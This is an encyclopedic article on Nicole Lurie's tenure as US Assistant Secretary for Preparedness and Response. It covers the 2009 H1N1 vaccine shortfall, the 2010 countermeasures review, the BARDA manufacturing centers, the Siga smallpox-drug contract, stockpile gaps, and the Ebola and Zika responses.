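# Nicole Lurie as US Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (2009–2017) and at CEPI

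## The office, the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2010 review

Nicole Lurie is an American physician and public health researcher who served as Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from July 2009 to January 2017. The office, also called ASPR, prepares the country for epidemics, bioterrorism and disasters, coordinates the federal medical response to them, and funds vaccines and drugs that companies would not develop for the ordinary market. Lurie later became a senior executive at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

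Lurie trained in medicine at the University of Pennsylvania and in public health at UCLA, practiced primary care, and became a professor at the University of Minnesota. From 1998 to 2001 she was principal deputy assistant secretary for health at HHS, where her work included planning for pandemic influenza. She then moved to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and studied how well communities would cope with a health emergency. By 2006 this work included 32 tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis such as a smallpox outbreak, and interviews with officials from 44 communities. Her research was mostly about how communities deliver help in an emergency, but as ASPR she also had to deal with manufacturing.

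### From threat to warehouse

Congress created the post in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2006. An earlier law, the Project BioShield Act of 2004, set up a fund for buying medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and devices used against an epidemic or an attack). The fund was meant to attract companies by guaranteeing a government buyer, but it attracted too few. In 2006 Congress also authorized money for the expensive late stages of development because the fund had proved too weak an incentive for research and development, as HHS conceded in *The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Review* (2010). The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a branch of the ASPR's office, handles both the development contracts and the BioShield purchases.

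HHS cannot spend BioShield money on a new drug against a bacterial weapon until the Department of Homeland Security issues a material threat determination. Homeland Security does so if it judges from the intelligence that the agent could endanger national security. HHS then works out with other departments what an attack would do to civilians, what kind of treatment the country needs and how much of it.

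The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Defense Department, which fund much of the basic research, make most of the decisions at the laboratory stage. If a candidate looks promising, BARDA can pay a company to scale up manufacturing and run the later studies, and it can commit BioShield money to a purchase once the product is reasonably far along. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the drug is safe and effective. Because it would be unethical to expose volunteers to a lethal agent, the FDA may accept evidence of effectiveness from animals under the Animal Rule. The finished drug goes to the Strategic National Stockpile. The 2006 act listed the stockpile among the ASPR's duties, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran it throughout Lurie's tenure. In an emergency, CDC ships the drug and state and local health departments hand it out.

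Lurie led this group of agencies, known as the countermeasures enterprise, but directly controlled only BARDA's part of it. She could not issue a threat determination, award an NIH grant or approve a drug, and Congress set the budget. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2010), the summary of a workshop held for her office, federally funded research did not always match the government's list of threats, and candidate products often reached BARDA too early in development for BARDA to take them on.

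The same office handled the federal health response to Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon bombing, and Lurie oversaw the federal response to the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. The 2009 influenza pandemic, which was already under way when she took office, shaped her agenda.

### A vaccine that came after the peak

Laboratories first detected the new H1N1 influenza virus in the United States in April 2009, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 June. Lurie took office in July. By then HHS had contracts with vaccine makers, who had the virus strain they needed to start production.

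Over the summer HHS told states and the public to expect 120 to 160 million doses in October, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). HHS later lowered its forecast to 45 million doses by mid-October and about 20 million a week after that. On 20 October states could order 12.8 million doses, according to CIDRAP News' *Sebelius vows supply of H1N1 vaccine will soon improve* (2009). By the end of the month, GAO found, HHS had allocated about 23 million doses and shipped fewer than 17 million.

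Vaccine was short when influenza was most widespread, in the weeks ending 24 and 31 October, when 48 of 50 states reported widespread activity. Supply reached 32.4 million doses on 4 November and 49.9 million on 18 November, but there was not enough for everyone who wanted the vaccine until late December. In the meantime, health departments cancelled clinics they had advertised. Officials in Fulton County, Georgia, told GAO that by the time they had vaccine for schoolchildren, parents had lost interest. About half of American adults were willing to get the vaccine when the outbreak began, but only about 23 percent got it. According to a CDC spokesperson cited by the National Academies, people used only 90 million of the 162 million doses made for the general public.

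The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists, described the vaccine delay in its *Report to the President on Reengineering the Influenza Vaccine Production Enterprise* (2010). It counted the weeks from the declaration that the country needed a vaccine. The second wave began at week 18 and peaked at about week 26, when the first doses arrived. There was enough vaccine for half the population at week 38, and enough for everyone would have taken until week 48. PCAST judged this three to five months too slow, and estimated that starting vaccination even one month earlier could have saved more than 2,000 lives.

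Most of the delay came from the way manufacturers make the vaccine. CDC prepares a strain and sends it to the companies, which adapt it until it grows well in fertilized hens' eggs and then grow it in bulk. Meanwhile, the FDA prepares the reagents that measure how much active material a batch contains. These rely on antibodies raised in sheep and can take 8 to 12 weeks to produce. Checking each batch for contamination takes about two more weeks, and then the vials still have to be filled. PCAST noted in a backgrounder that the first doses take at least 20 weeks even in a good year. Companies had little reason to change a method that works well enough for seasonal flu vaccine, a low-margin product.

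In 2009, the virus appeared about three months later than planning for a seasonal vaccine normally starts, and it was still circulating when schools reopened, according to testimony by Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, reported in CIDRAP News' *CDC says vaccine shortage likely to outlast current H1N1 wave* (2009). The virus also grew poorly in eggs. Lurie testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 November that the early yield was 0.2 to 0.5 doses per egg, while her questioner gave about three as normal. CIDRAP News' *House committees probe pandemic vaccine decisions* reported that manufacturers described a milder shortfall, with a third to a half of the usual yield, and that one of them said finding a better strain took ten weeks. Lurie also cited trouble with new filling lines, the late completion of seasonal vaccine and a decision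 by one manufacturer's home country.

Lurie did not cause any of this, but she was more closely involved in two other matters. One was the choice not to use adjuvants, additives that strengthen the immune response so that a scarce supply can protect more people. Other countries used them. Lurie told a Senate committee that experts had reviewed the choice several times and kept to it, according to MDedge's *Feds Give Reasons for H1N1 Vaccine Shortage*. Switching would have taken ordinary vaccine out of the system during the changeover, and officials feared that an unfamiliar product would shake public confidence. That fear was a guess about public opinion, but a reasonable one given how many Americans already distrusted the vaccine.

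The other was the forecasts. Lurie testified that HHS had based them on experience with seasonal and avian flu vaccines and had been too optimistic. BARDA's director told GAO that the forecasts became more accurate in November, after HHS put its own staff in the vaccine plants and made manufacturers report their schedules in a standard form. HHS could not have made the virus grow faster, but these steps needed no new technology. If HHS had taken them in the summer, it might have promised less vaccine, and states might have planned for the amount they were actually going to get.

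### The review

On 1 December 2009, with vaccine still scarce, HHS Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered a review of the whole countermeasures enterprise and put Lurie's office in charge. The deadline was 31 March 2010, according to slides by Lurie's senior science adviser, George Korch (*Transforming a Medical Countermeasures Enterprise to Meet Long-range National Needs*). HHS published the review on 19 August, nearly five months late.

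According to an appendix, staff read the literature, examined what had helped and hindered past successes, and interviewed drug companies, investors and state and local health officials. At the Institute of Medicine workshop in February 2010, Lurie asked participants for frank and very specific proposals. Consultants working for her office presented case studies of programs for anthrax, smallpox and other threats. The consultants found that three things kept experienced companies away: the government did not say clearly what it wanted, the market was unpredictable, and nobody could be sure what the FDA would require.

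Lurie also asked the National Biodefense Science Board, an outside advisory committee, to examine leadership and accountability. According to Mondaq (2010), the board found the government poorly coordinated and urged HHS to name its top three development priorities, with deadlines, and to empower the ASPR as operational leader. HHS agreed with the finding but took neither step in the published review.

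Before the review, the government had mostly picked known threats and bought a product for each. Developing or buying one product can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the government has to pay again when the stock expires. Worse, stockpiled anthrax drugs do not help against a new virus. HHS's central argument in the review was that the government should keep buying for known threats while building the "nimble, flexible capacity" to make a countermeasure against an unknown one, whether it came from nature or, as synthetic biology spread, from a laboratory. This meant favoring platform technologies, which developers can adapt to a new pathogen without starting again, ideally using only its genetic sequence.

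H1N1 is good evidence for half of that argument, because it showed that slow manufacturing can waste an otherwise successful vaccine. But influenza was a known threat. The country had planned for a flu pandemic for years, and manufacturers already had licensed products to adapt. The case for general-purpose capacity rested more on possible future threats than on H1N1.

### Four initiatives and their fate

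HHS proposed four new initiatives and found about $1.9 billion for them, largely by reallocating pandemic flu money. Lurie broke down the funding at the press conference, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS sees greater federal role in building biodefense tools* (2010).

| Purpose | Planned funds |
|---|---|
| Regulatory science at the FDA | about $170 million |
| Flexible manufacturing, including the new centers | $678 million |
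| Turning NIH discoveries into products | $33 million |
| Better influenza vaccine production | $822 million |
| Strategic investment firm | about $200 million |

The largest share of the funding went to influenza, despite the discussion of unknown threats. Less than 2 percent went to early discovery, where HHS had found that promising ideas were being lost because there was no one to develop them.

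**Regulatory science** covers the tests, standards and animal models that regulators use to judge a product. Many industry representatives interviewed for the review had ranked improving it among the best incentives the government could offer. HHS proposed FDA "action teams" that would work with developers on high-priority products from an early stage, and a legal review of ideas such as a restricted license for drugs that only the stockpile would hold. The FDA took on the work as its Medical Countermeasures Initiative. In a progress briefing to PCAST on 8 March 2011, HHS (2011) reported early progress on the two-week contamination check, saying the FDA had approved a rapid sterility test from the manufacturer Novartis. Replacing the sheep antibodies was taking longer, and the FDA and CDC were still comparing alternatives.

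**Manufacturing centers.** HHS would contract for facilities that could help small companies with development in normal times and make vaccine in an emergency.

Academic scientists often did not realize that a finding could become a drug, or did not know what to do next. To add to the drug pipeline, HHS wanted dedicated staff to search NIH grants for such findings and guide the researchers, a role Fauci compared to a sherpa's. Korch described the resulting plan as a Concept Acceleration Program at Fauci's institute.

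HHS's influenza proposals, under the same heading, called for faster tests, better seed strains and at least three vaccine candidates that don't require growing virus in eggs or cells. Manufacturers make these recombinant vaccines by using genetic engineering to produce only the viral protein that the immune system has to recognize. By March 2011 BARDA was supporting three developers, Protein Sciences, Novavax and VaxInnate. The contracts required first doses within 12 weeks and 50 million doses within six months.

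The FDA licensed Flucelvax, a Novartis vaccine grown in animal cells instead of eggs, in November 2012 and Flublok, the Protein Sciences vaccine, in January 2013. Both egg-free vaccines were licensed during Lurie's tenure, but she inherited the projects. HHS had supported Novartis's cell-based work since 2006 and had signed the Protein Sciences contract in June 2009, a month before she arrived. *Recombinant vaccine for pandemic flu*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, attacked the delay in awarding that contract. HHS had not asked for proposals until October 2007 and then took twenty months to choose. Lurie's office deserves credit for seeing the work through and for adding two more candidates, though neither reached the market while she was in office. Most American flu vaccine still came from eggs when she left.

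The proposed investment firm was modeled on In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies. While BARDA pays for particular products, the firm would take stakes in small companies whose technology had both commercial potential and a use in emergencies. It would accept more risk than a government office can and wait longer for results. HHS named three areas of interest: new antimicrobials, drugs that act on the patient's biology instead of on the germ, and platform technologies.

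The firm departed further from how HHS normally works than the other three initiatives did, and HHS needed permission from Congress to create it. In the March 2011 briefing, HHS still described the firm as a future plan. Congress gave the authority in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, a month before Lurie left office. BARDA Ventures, the partnership that put the idea into practice, started in 2021, eleven years after the 2010 review.

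### Management, and what the review left out

HHS also proposed three changes to its own management. First, one official would work solely on coordinating product development, and a new Enterprise Senior Council would make decisions across all threats. The board it replaced had dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but not with pandemic flu, which had no equivalent body before H1N1. Second, HHS would reassess its requirements for existing and future products, this time counting the needs of children, whom planners tended to consider last. Third, the agencies would draw up a joint five-year budget plan that included the cost of replacing expired stock.

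In March 2011 HHS listed a single governance system for all countermeasures among its changes but did not mention a development leader. It published a new strategy for the enterprise in 2012. When Congress renewed the preparedness law in 2013, it required the ASPR to prepare the five-year budget plan, but Congress still decided the funding each year.

The sharpest contemporary criticism concerned leadership. Phil Russell, a former senior adviser to the ASPR's office, gave the review a C+ when CIDRAP News asked him on the day of its release, before he had read all of it. He liked the FDA proposals and the short-term fixes for flu vaccine. But he found the leadership section very vague, worried that HHS would spread the money across too many organizations, and thought the problem was a lack of effective leadership rather than a lack of coordination. "Someone has to make it happen and be accountable,"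 he said. The science board had told HHS much the same in March.

HHS chose to leave a larger gap by confining the review to the path from product concept to stockpile. It left out disease surveillance, distribution and local public health, while admitting that spending on development is "of limited value" without the means to detect a threat or deliver a countermeasure. HHS explained that the National Health Security Strategy of December 2009 already covered those needs and that an implementation plan would follow.

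Faster vaccine production would have solved only some of the problems of 2009. Shipping went well. CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that an existing childhood vaccination program had delivered over 100 million doses to more than 70,000 sites, and state officials largely agreed with him. But neighboring counties set different rules about who could have the vaccine, a 100-dose minimum order was too big for small clinics, and tens of millions of doses went unused. Earlier supply would have helped, since more people wanted the vaccine in October than in January, but it would not have fixed the inconsistent rules or the minimum order. Lurie knew about these distribution problems from her years at RAND, and she had told Congress in November 2009 that chronic underinvestment in public health had real consequences. Seven months after the review, her department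 warned PCAST in a briefing that distribution and use of pandemic countermeasures "will become the critical choke points."

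## Manufacturing centers, a smallpox drug and the national stockpile

The most visible product of the 2010 review was a set of three vaccine plants, which HHS called Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. On 15 June 2012 BARDA awarded contracts to Emergent, a Maryland company that made the only licensed anthrax vaccine, to the drug company Novartis, and to the Texas A&M University System. The federal share was $399.7 million, according to HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing*, and the partners were to contribute up to $194 million.

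### Plants on standby

In return for the subsidy, each center had to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months of receiving the virus, with the first doses ready in 12 weeks. HHS (2012) expected the three centers together to supply a quarter of the country's pandemic vaccine in that time, which implies a total of 600 million doses, or about two per person. The target was ambitious, given that only one company had been able to make H1N1 vaccine entirely in the United States in 2009.

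Pandemics are rare, so the plants needed other work between them. Under the contracts described in GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014), the centers would offer small countermeasure companies 24 kinds of help, from making trial batches to dealing with the FDA. HHS could claim half of each center's time for this, and if it ordered less than six months' work in a year, it had to pay the center for the shortfall. The centers could also take commercial work, as long as they switched to flu vaccine when HHS asked. BARDA could keep renewing the contracts for up to 25 years.

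BARDA spent about $40 million more on a fill-and-finish network of four companies, which would put vaccine into vials and package it. Problems with filling lines had added to the 2009 delays. The network was meant to handle 117 million extra doses in 12 weeks.

In 2014 GAO could not yet judge the centers because BARDA had not ordered anything from them. CIDRAP's *GAO* reported that HHS officials told the auditors the centers were almost a year ahead of schedule. BARDA had found 23 development contracts that the centers could support and expected enough demand and money over the next two years, but the outside groups GAO interviewed were unsure about both.

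Their doubts proved justified. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) added up what the government had spent at each site.

| Center | Construction and setup | Orders before Covid-19 | Capacity reserved for Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | $136.7 million | $32.1 million | $506.4 million |
| Novartis (later CSL Seqirus) | $89.6 million | none | none |
| Texas A&M | $176.7 million | $1.1 million | $272.4 million |

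Before Covid-19, BARDA placed six orders worth about $33 million, or roughly $4 million a year. BARDA and one of the sites estimated that keeping a single plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. At that rate, keeping all three ready for two to four years would have cost as much as building them. When a team from BARDA and the Defense Department inspected the centers in 2018, two were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. CSL Seqirus, which had taken over the Novartis plant, left the program that year.

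The promise to pay for idle time should have protected the centers, but BARDA officials told GAO that they avoided formally declaring the sites ready to help other companies because that would have triggered fees BARDA had no money to pay. Representatives of one site said it could not hire a full staff as a result.

Private customers stayed away too, partly because they feared the government would push them out of the plant in an emergency, according to two sites. The clause giving HHS use of the plants in a pandemic therefore made it harder to keep them in practice beforehand. The centers also had no history of making FDA-approved countermeasures, which made delays more likely, and few companies will risk a delay on a product with a small market.

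Lurie's office shares the blame for this with its successors. HHS's budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2020, which were drawn up after she left, did not include the money BARDA had requested to sustain the centers. At least four of the six orders, including work on Ebola and Zika vaccines, date from her tenure. But her office had no secure source of money for anything after construction when it signed contracts that could run for 25 years, and outsiders were already asking about that in 2014.

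### Covid-19 and the successor program

In 2020 BARDA needed the plants immediately, so it reserved capacity at Emergent and Texas A&M without inviting other manufacturers to bid. According to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*, the agency said it had to act before private companies could "capture" the space. BARDA then spent more than twenty times as much in two years as it had on all earlier orders, and sent staff and manufacturing experts to help.

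This did not make up for the idle years. BARDA officials told GAO that the sites had to build quality systems that a working factory would already have tested, and that their experience with small trial batches did not carry over to commercial production. At Texas A&M's main subcontractor, auditors found inconsistent records and departures from procedure. At Emergent, one vaccine contaminated another, and the company stopped production from April to July 2021. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* put the number of discarded doses at nearly 400 million. None of the centers met the goal of reliably making vaccine for the whole country.

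Emergent and HHS ended their contract in November 2021. In *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement*, Emergent BioSolutions called the program a logical idea that all administrations had failed to fund properly, and GAO's findings agree on the funding. The company also acknowledged difficulties in scaling up two new vaccines in the same facility. Those difficulties show a drawback of the multi-product plants that the 2010 review called for, because sharing a plant also makes cross-contamination possible. A factory with years of regular production might have managed both vaccines, but Emergent was learning during a pandemic.

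HHS announced the end of the program in 2022, and the BioMaP-Consortium replaced it in January 2024. Companies join the consortium and compete for individual projects under looser contracting rules than the centers had. BARDA hoped this would attract established manufacturers, whose commercial business would keep their workers in practice at little cost to the government. ATI reported that the first awards, totaling $18.5 million, went to two companies for the ingredients of essential medicines.

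The consortium's work in 2026 has a similar emphasis. In August, BARDA's *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory* (2026) sought companies to hold reserves of drug ingredients. In September, BioMaP-Consortium's *Request for Project Proposals* sought domestic plants that could take a drug from raw ingredient to finished product. These are sensible responses to shortages, but a reserve of drug ingredients can't replace the capacity to make 50 million doses of vaccine in four months. GAO has closed its recommendation that BARDA plan for the risks that made the centers fail, after seeing BARDA's risk-management guide in September 2025 and its tracking tool in May 2026. BARDA now has a method for spotting such problems, but funding is a separate matter. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026)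 still names sustaining domestic manufacturing as one of the agency's two main challenges, along with maintaining the stockpile.

### The Siga contract

Lurie's office paid for the centers so that products could be made later, but it bought ST-246 specifically for smallpox. The drug, now called tecovirimat and sold as TPOXX, is an antiviral pill for people who already have the disease. The United States owned enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, at about $3 a dose, but the vaccine reliably prevents death only if people get it within about four days of exposure. Smallpox no longer circulates, and the only known stocks of the virus are in one American and one Russian institution.

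HHS had asked for bids to supply a smallpox antiviral in March 2009, before Lurie took office, and limited the competition to small businesses. In October 2010 it chose Siga Technologies, a New York company. The deal was worth at least $500 million and as much as $2.8 billion with all its options, according to CIDRAP's *SIGA gets federal contract to produce smallpox antiviral* (2010). Chimerix, the losing bidder, objected that Siga was not a small business. The Small Business Administration agreed, because Siga was affiliated with billionaire Ronald Perelman's holding company.

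HHS chose to deal only with Siga rather than give the contract to Chimerix or reopen the competition to companies of any size, David Willman reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Cost, need questioned in $433-million smallpox drug deal*. In a written justification in December 2010, officials said the country needed an antiviral within five years and only Siga could deliver one in time. Brian Goodger, an HHS contracting officer, called this reasoning "a stretch" in an internal email. In February 2011 HHS cancelled the original contract and asked Siga for a new proposal.

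Because Siga had no competitor to set the price, federal law required HHS to judge whether the company's offer was fair and reasonable. HHS negotiators looked at Siga's costs and other drugs made in small volumes, and wanted to pay about $170 per course of treatment. Siga replied that its costs were irrelevant and that the price should reflect the value of its intellectual property. The government had already put $115 million into developing the drug. In March, Richard Hatchett, BARDA's chief medical officer and later the head of CEPI, called Siga's projected 180 percent profit "outrageous" in a memo.

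Talks broke down in early April. On 6 April Siga's chief executive, Eric Rose, asked for a more senior official who could consider the policy issues. Two days later Lurie wrote to Rose that the "most senior procurement official" would take over, and added, "I trust this will be satisfactory to you." Her deputy then replaced the lead negotiator with Goodger, who had doubted the case for excluding other companies. On 13 May HHS awarded the $433 million contract for 1.7 million courses.

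The $433 million contract for 1.7 million courses works out to about $255 a course, half as much again as the $170 the negotiators had wanted. But this overstates the price of the pills, because the contract also paid for late-stage development, including a large safety study and a children's version, according to HHS's *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011). If that work cost, say, $50 million, the price falls to about $225. It would have had to cost about $144 million for HHS to have got the pills at $170. HHS probably paid more than the negotiators had wanted, but outsiders can't tell how much more because neither side disclosed the actual price or the final profit margin.

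The contract also had an option for 12 million more courses, which would have brought its value to $2.8 billion, or about $197 a course, closer to the negotiators' figure. Chimerix protested again, this time to GAO, and HHS gave up the option. Taylor reported in *Chimerix drops BARDA protest after contract modification* that Chimerix then withdrew its protest. GAO's review ended without a ruling on the award. The settlement allowed a competitive purchase of a second drug, and the FDA has since approved one, Chimerix's Tembexa.

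### Lurie's defense and her critics

Lurie told the Los Angeles Times that HHS had awarded the contract strictly on merit. She pointed to the 2004 material threat determination for smallpox, made under President Bush, and declined to estimate the probability of an attack. She said that in her time in office "it's the unexpected that always happens." She also said she had discussed the need for a smallpox antiviral with the White House and with Sebelius, but not which company should make it.

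She also denied having spoken or written to Rose about the contract, and said that doing so would have been inappropriate. An HHS spokeswoman then acknowledged the letter and said it reflected the purchase's importance to national security. Lurie's denial was therefore wrong by her department's account, and the letter was improper by the standard she had given. She may have forgotten a short letter that her staff had drafted, but it was not routine, because it gave Siga a new negotiator two days after the company had asked for one. The letter does not show that she set the price or told Goodger to accept Siga's terms.

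Perelman was also a major donor, mostly to Democrats, and until January 2011 Rose sat on the National Biodefense Science Board, which advised Lurie. Willman did not produce evidence that either connection influenced the award, and Rose had been appointed during the Bush administration.

D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox, objected to the purchase itself. The country already had a vaccine, he said, and "we've got a limited amount of money." Thomas Mack, an epidemiologist who had fought smallpox outbreaks in Pakistan, called the plan a waste of time and money. Lurie's answer about the threat determination only partly addresses these objections. The determination made the purchase possible, but it did not establish that a second line of defense was worth $433 million, or that HHS should buy it from Siga. HHS based its argument for the quantity on an estimate that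 an attack could leave 1.7 million people needing treatment. I don't think either side settled the hard question of whether to insure against an event whose probability nobody can estimate.

### Approval and the mpox trials

In 2010 and 2011, officials at HHS and the FDA saw no clear route to approval for tecovirimat because they doubted that animal studies could show it would work in people. Lurie said HHS would not have gone ahead unless it thought there was a route. She was right on this point, as the FDA approved the drug in July 2018 under the Animal Rule. Most treated monkeys and rabbits survived infections with related viruses that killed nearly all the untreated ones, and 359 healthy volunteers took the drug without serious safety problems.

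The closest thing to a human test of tecovirimat against smallpox came from trials in patients with mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus. The PALM007 trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo randomly assigned 597 hospitalized patients to tecovirimat or a placebo. The drug did not make their lesions heal meaningfully faster. About 1.7 percent of patients died, with no difference between the groups. This was well below the country's usual mpox death rate, which suggests that good hospital care helped more than the drug did. A second trial, STOMP, tested tecovirimat in several countries against the strain behind the 2022 outbreak. The NIH stopped enrolling patients in late 2024 after an interim analysis found no benefit in healing time or pain.

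These results weaken the case for the drug but do not refute it. Most mpox patients recover anyway, so a trial could miss a benefit that would matter in smallpox, which killed about 30 percent of its victims. But the animals got the drug within days of infection, while the stockpiled drug is meant for people who are already visibly ill, much like the patients in the trials.

BARDA signed a second contract with Siga for the drug in 2018, worth about $600 million. Siga guaranteed the original pills for only 38 months, so the drug has to be bought repeatedly to maintain the stockpile. In its 2026 budget plan, ASPR estimates that the stockpile will need $277 million for the capsules and $48 million for an intravenous version over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. These figures are estimates of need, not signed orders. ASPR also calls for a next-generation smallpox drug in case the virus becomes resistant.

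### The masks nobody replaced

Replacement costs also help explain the stockpile's best-known gap, a shortage of N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles). The government released about 85 million of them during the 2009 pandemic, most of its supply, and had replaced few by the time Covid-19 arrived. In early 2020 HHS had about 12 million usable N95s, while officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic.

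CDC bought the stockpile's supplies from an annual appropriation, which fell from roughly $600 million in fiscal 2010 to less than $500 million in 2013. Lurie did not control that money, but as head of the countermeasures enterprise she had a say in the stockpile's priorities. The money had to cover both masks and replacements for expiring drugs against anthrax and other threats. Hospitals buy masks in normal times, but hardly anyone except the government buys anthrax drugs. That is a reason to spend scarce money on the drugs, and ASPR still gives priority to countermeasures without a commercial market. In a pandemic, however, all hospitals want masks at the same time.

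At roughly a dollar each, 85 million masks would have cost less than the $144 million in dispute over the Siga price. But HHS could not have spent BioShield money on masks for pandemic influenza, because pandemic influenza had no threat determination.

In any case, restocking 85 million masks would have met only about nine days of a need of 3.5 billion a year. BARDA took a more promising approach in 2015, while Lurie was in charge, when it paid the manufacturer Halyard Health to design a machine that could make up to 1.5 million N95s a day. Halyard delivered the plans in September 2018, under her successor, but HHS did not build the machine, the Washington Post reported in April 2020. One machine running every day could have made almost 550 million masks a year, more than six times what the stockpile gave out in 2009. It would have needed filter material and trained workers, though, and money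 to keep it ready between pandemics.

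## Ebola, Zika and vaccine development at CEPI

A vaccine trial can show protection only while people are still catching the disease. If developers start too late, they may have a safe vaccine but no way to find out whether it works. Lurie faced this problem with Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016, and she has tried to solve it in much of her later work at CEPI.

Developers normally test a vaccine in animals, then in people in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 examines doses and immune responses in hundreds of people, and Phase 3 compares how often people fall ill among thousands who are vaccinated or unvaccinated. Only Phase 3 needs an outbreak, but the outbreak can easily end before the earlier steps are finished.

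In March 2013, Lurie had argued for starting research earlier in emergencies, in a New England Journal of Medicine article, *Research as a Part of Public Health Emergency Response*. Her co-authors included Francis Collins, who directed the NIH, and Thomas Frieden of the CDC. By the time researchers have designed a study, found money and obtained ethical approval, the emergency is often over. Lurie and her co-authors therefore proposed doing as much of this as possible beforehand. Officials would list the questions each kind of disaster was likely to raise, draft general-purpose study plans, and have an ethics board review them. They would also arrange for researchers and a quick source of funds.

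The article was mainly about emergencies in the United States. The next big test was the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where no American ethics board could approve a trial by itself.

### Ebola, 2014–2016

The West African Ebola epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. The World Health Organization (WHO) received the first reports in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August. Two vaccine candidates had already protected monkeys, one of them as early as 2005. Neither had been through a human trial, because earlier outbreaks had been small and companies saw no market.

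BARDA first backed a treatment, the antibody drug ZMapp, with a $24.9 million contract in September 2014. In December it awarded $12.9 million to the drug company GSK and $30 million to a subsidiary of NewLink Genetics to improve production of the two leading vaccines. In *Public Health Emergency Response*, his testimony as acting BARDA director, Hatchett (2016) said that ASPR's contracting office awarded most of its Ebola contracts within 60 days, compared with a federal standard of 180. BARDA also gave developers access to its animal laboratories, clinical trial network and manufacturing centers, which it was using together for the first time.

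The trials still started too late. Phase 1 began in September 2014, when the epidemic was near its worst, and manufacturers had few doses to spare. Researchers also disagreed about whether they could ethically give some people a placebo when Ebola was killing so many. Luciana Borio of the FDA argued for rigorous studies at a Senate hearing (Senate HELP Committee, *Medical and Public Health Preparedness and Response*, 2017). She warned that urgency could become an excuse for unsound studies that fail to detect harm. Because many Ebola patients survive with basic care, she said, a useless drug with serious side effects could kill people who would have lived without it.

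In Liberia, American and Liberian researchers started a vaccine trial in February 2015 and planned to enroll about 28,000 people. New cases had almost stopped by then, so they reduced enrollment to 1,500 volunteers and measured safety and immune responses instead of protection. The trial of the drug ZMapp enrolled only 72 of a planned 200 patients. Fewer patients died in the group that got the drug, but there were too few patients in the trial to determine whether it worked.

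From March 2015, researchers in Guinea tested an Ebola vaccine by vaccinating people who had been in contact with a patient, together with those people's own contacts. They vaccinated some of these groups, or rings, immediately and others three weeks later. None of the 5,837 people who got the vaccine developed Ebola ten or more days afterward, compared with 23 cases among people who had not received it. The vaccine, now called Ervebo, won FDA approval in December 2019. Although work on the vaccine had begun nearly a decade before the outbreak, the trial did not start until about a year after the first reports to WHO.

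### Who was in charge?

In September 2014 a man who had flown from Liberia fell ill with Ebola in Dallas, and two of his nurses caught the virus. HHS then sorted hospitals into three tiers. Frontline hospitals would recognize and isolate possible cases, assessment hospitals would care for patients until a laboratory confirmed the diagnosis, and specially equipped treatment centers would treat confirmed cases. In February 2015 HHS offered states and cities $194.5 million through Lurie's Hospital Preparedness Program. The money covered protective equipment, staff training, plans for moving patients, and a network of regional treatment centers.

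Lurie testified to the Senate health committee on 26 February. By then, she said, nearly three-quarters of American hospitals belonged to local coalitions that planned for emergencies together. She credited her office's new capabilities with getting Ebola countermeasures into trials in West Africa. In her written statement in *Medical and Public Health Preparedness and Response* (Lurie, 2015), she said the country had moved from a "one-bug, one-drug" approach to one that could produce new countermeasures during an emergency. That claim was premature, because the two leading Ebola vaccines were older projects that the government had helped to speed up, and nobody yet knew whether either worked.

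Senator Richard Burr, who had written the 2006 preparedness law, was more concerned about leadership. He said Congress had created the ASPR to settle who was in charge in a health emergency, yet nobody seemed to know during Ebola. The White House had appointed a separate Ebola coordinator, and when Burr called to ask who was in charge, he got yet another name.

Lurie replied that the President was in charge of a complex emergency and the Secretary was in charge within HHS, and that the Secretary had brought the agencies together every day. When Burr complained that nobody would raise a hand and say "I'm in charge," Lurie said that she was. Burr told her he was not criticizing her individually.

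Both had a point. The law made Lurie the lead for public health emergencies at HHS, but Ebola also involved the Pentagon and the State Department, which the law did not let her direct. That explains why the White House wanted a coordinator, but it does not explain why its staff could not give a senator one name. Burr also complained that HHS did not send Congress the five-year countermeasures budget required by the 2013 law until he had scheduled the hearing.

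### Zika and the missing money

WHO declared an emergency over Zika in February 2016. The mosquito-borne virus usually causes mild illness but can severely damage a fetus's brain. The federal government had no licensed vaccine, few diagnostic tests and no way to screen donated blood.

The blood supply was the most urgent problem in Puerto Rico, where Zika was spreading. On 24 February, ASPR's contracting office learned that blood collection there would have to stop by 1 March. It signed a $4.6 million contract on 3 March to ship blood from the mainland, Hatchett testified. Shipments soon came to nearly 5,000 units a week, enough for the whole territory. They could stop once a Roche screening test became available. HHS could solve this problem quickly because blood banks already had the blood and only needed a contract to ship it.

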